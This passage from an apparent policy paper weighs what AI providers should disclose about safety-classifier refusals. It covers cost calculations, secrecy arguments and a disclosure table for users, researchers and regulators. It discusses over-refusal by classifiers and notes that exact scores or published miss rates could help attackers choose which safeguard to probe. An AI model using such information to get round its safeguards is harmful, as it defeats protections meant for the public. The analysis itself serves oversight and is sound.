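Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on the rule, as a rough calculation shows. In the invented Service A, a classifier wrongly blocks 4,995 requests a month and correctly blocks 900. Suppose each request comes from a different person, and that naming the policy area saves 1,000 of the wrongly refused users $20 worth of time each, for a total benefit of $20,000. Suppose it also helps 1% of the correctly refused users, or nine people, obtain prohibited answers. Disclosure is then worthwhile if each of those answers does less than about $2,200 of damage.

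Copied song lyrics would probably pass that test, and working malware might not. For biological weapons, if one success could cause $1 billion of damage, one additional success every 50,000 months would cancel out the benefit. No experiment could measure a risk that small, so the decision depends on whether the label gives an attacker new information. An exact score would, but a broad label probably wouldn't if the person already knows that the request concerned a dangerous virus.

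The same calculation could justify hiding almost anything, including the refusal itself. It also leaves out the harm of wrongful refusals in dangerous fields, where a vaccine researcher or someone defending a hospital's network may lose more than $20 worth of time.

Cofone and Strandburg add that companies have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. They treat a company that makes important decisions about people as an agent of the public, whose interests may differ from the company's. An agent can use secrecy to hide bias, careless work or decisions that serve its own interests. Their example is Amazon's experimental system for screening job applications, which systematically disadvantaged women. They also describe New York City's school admissions lottery, where officials defended secrecy partly by saying that parents would game the system, although parents can't change the random numbers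 that partly determine the results.

This charge also applies to AI refusals. A classifier might block more harmless questions in one language than in another, or a company might avoid paying for better training data. Commercial self-interest is easiest to see in the `frontier_llm` category, which restricts work on competing models.

Error rates can help outsiders judge whether a company's fear of evasion is sincere. Anthropic's willingness to block many harmless biology requests makes its concern about evasion more believable, but it also means many users could benefit from an explanation. At the other extreme, the invented Service C answered three quarters of prohibited requests. If its owner cited evasion as a reason to disclose nothing, regulators should suspect that it was hiding a poor safeguard.

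Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can be best when a decision system is useful but easy to game, and one that is harder to game would be too difficult or expensive to build. This may be true of some AI classifiers, but a company should have to show that it is for each field it withholds.

### Who should see each field

Providers can disclose more to some readers of the log than to others. The table lists a proposed level of detail and delay for each reader. It applies to a provider's own safeguards in areas where misuse could be serious. For low-risk rules, such as limits on the topics an assistant will discuss, users could see more.

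| Log field | User | Developer | Vetted researcher | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At once: blocked, declined, sent to a weaker model or deliberately weakened | At once: the same, for its own product | After three months: coded records | On request: full records | Every three months: totals |
| Deciding component | At once: account limit, classifier or model | At once: the same | After three months: exact component and version | On request: exact component and version | Every three months: totals by type |
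| Rule | At once: policy area and a link to the published rule | At once: the same, and whose rule it was | After three months: exact clause and version | On request: the same, including unpublished rules | At once: the published rules; every three months: totals by area |
| Score and threshold | Never; on appeal, "borderline" or "clear" | Never | Once the classifier is out of use: ranges, in a secure room | On request: exact figures | Never |
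| Tests of what triggered the refusal | On appeal: a general description | At once: general advice on common mistakes | After six months: results for a sample, in a secure room | On request: full results | Once a year: a summary |
| Fallback | At once: the model that answered | At once: every model that tried | After three months: full routing | On request: full routing | At once: the general policy |
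| Account restriction | At once: policy area, length and how to appeal | At once: that a restriction applies, but not the user's history | After six months: coded reasons, without identities | On request: the evidence used | Every three months: totals |
| Prompt | At once: the user's own | At once: those sent through its product, if kept | After three months: a random sample, in a secure room | On request: a sample | Never |
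| Appeal result | At once: the decision and a short reason | At once: decisions on its own appeals | After three months: coded results | On request: full file | Every three months: totals |

The user and developer columns are similar because almost anyone can become a developer by opening an API account. A provider therefore can't keep information from attackers by giving it only to developers, and developers can also show their customers whatever they receive. Developers need more detail about their own products, but the provider should treat anything it sends them as public.

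Withholding scores from users is a hard choice. A biologist who knew that her request had barely crossed the threshold would have a stronger case for an appeal, and Google already returns scores for some kinds of harmful content. But for biology and cybersecurity, an immediate score could help an attacker. A reviewer could instead tell the biologist whether the result was "borderline" or "clear". This would give her most of what she needs while revealing at most one extra bit of information, and only after a person had examined the case. If reviews take weeks or rarely happen, however, this compromise is little better than withholding the result entirely.

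Disclosing the policy area behind a refusal can also be sensitive when the user does not expect it. It can show someone hiding a dangerous purpose that the classifier detected the subject, but it can also show an innocent user that a classifier mislabeled the request, as when Fable classified a question about fruit as a cybersecurity risk. Innocent users probably benefit more, because they have no other explanation for the refusal, while someone hiding their purpose already suspects one. A company with evidence of serious misuse could reasonably use a broader label, such as "restricted scientific work".

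Researchers might object to waiting until a classifier is retired to see its scores, because a company could keep a biased one in use for years. The company could reply that even delayed disclosure carries some risk, because a new version may share the old one's weaknesses. To settle this, a regulator could cap the delay at, say, one year and allow extensions only when the company shows a specific danger.

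Companies should publish their rates of wrongful refusals for every policy area. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing error rates raises no legitimate concern about gaming, and that is true of these rates. But publishing the share of dangerous requests that each safeguard misses could help someone seeking prohibited help choose which safeguard to test. A loan applicant has no similar way to choose to belong to the group for which a lender makes the most mistakes. Regulators should see the detailed miss rates immediately, while the public gets rates for broader areas. The company could publish the detailed figures after it has fixed the weakness.

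Companies might also object to giving regulators everything, since officials can leak or misuse records, as in Colombia. Secure access and a log of who opened each file would reduce that risk. If regulators couldn't see the records either, nobody outside the company could tell whether secrecy was protecting the public or the company.

Cofone and Strandburg propose a procedure for such disputes. A company first publishes its error rates and the distribution of its decisions across groups. If these show a large disparity or an unexplained pattern of mistakes, the company must give a good justification or disclose more. A company that can't produce any error rates fails the minimum standard. For refusals, the company would also have to tell the regulator which field it wanted to withhold, what someone could do with that field, and why disclosing less detail or delaying disclosure would not be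 enough.
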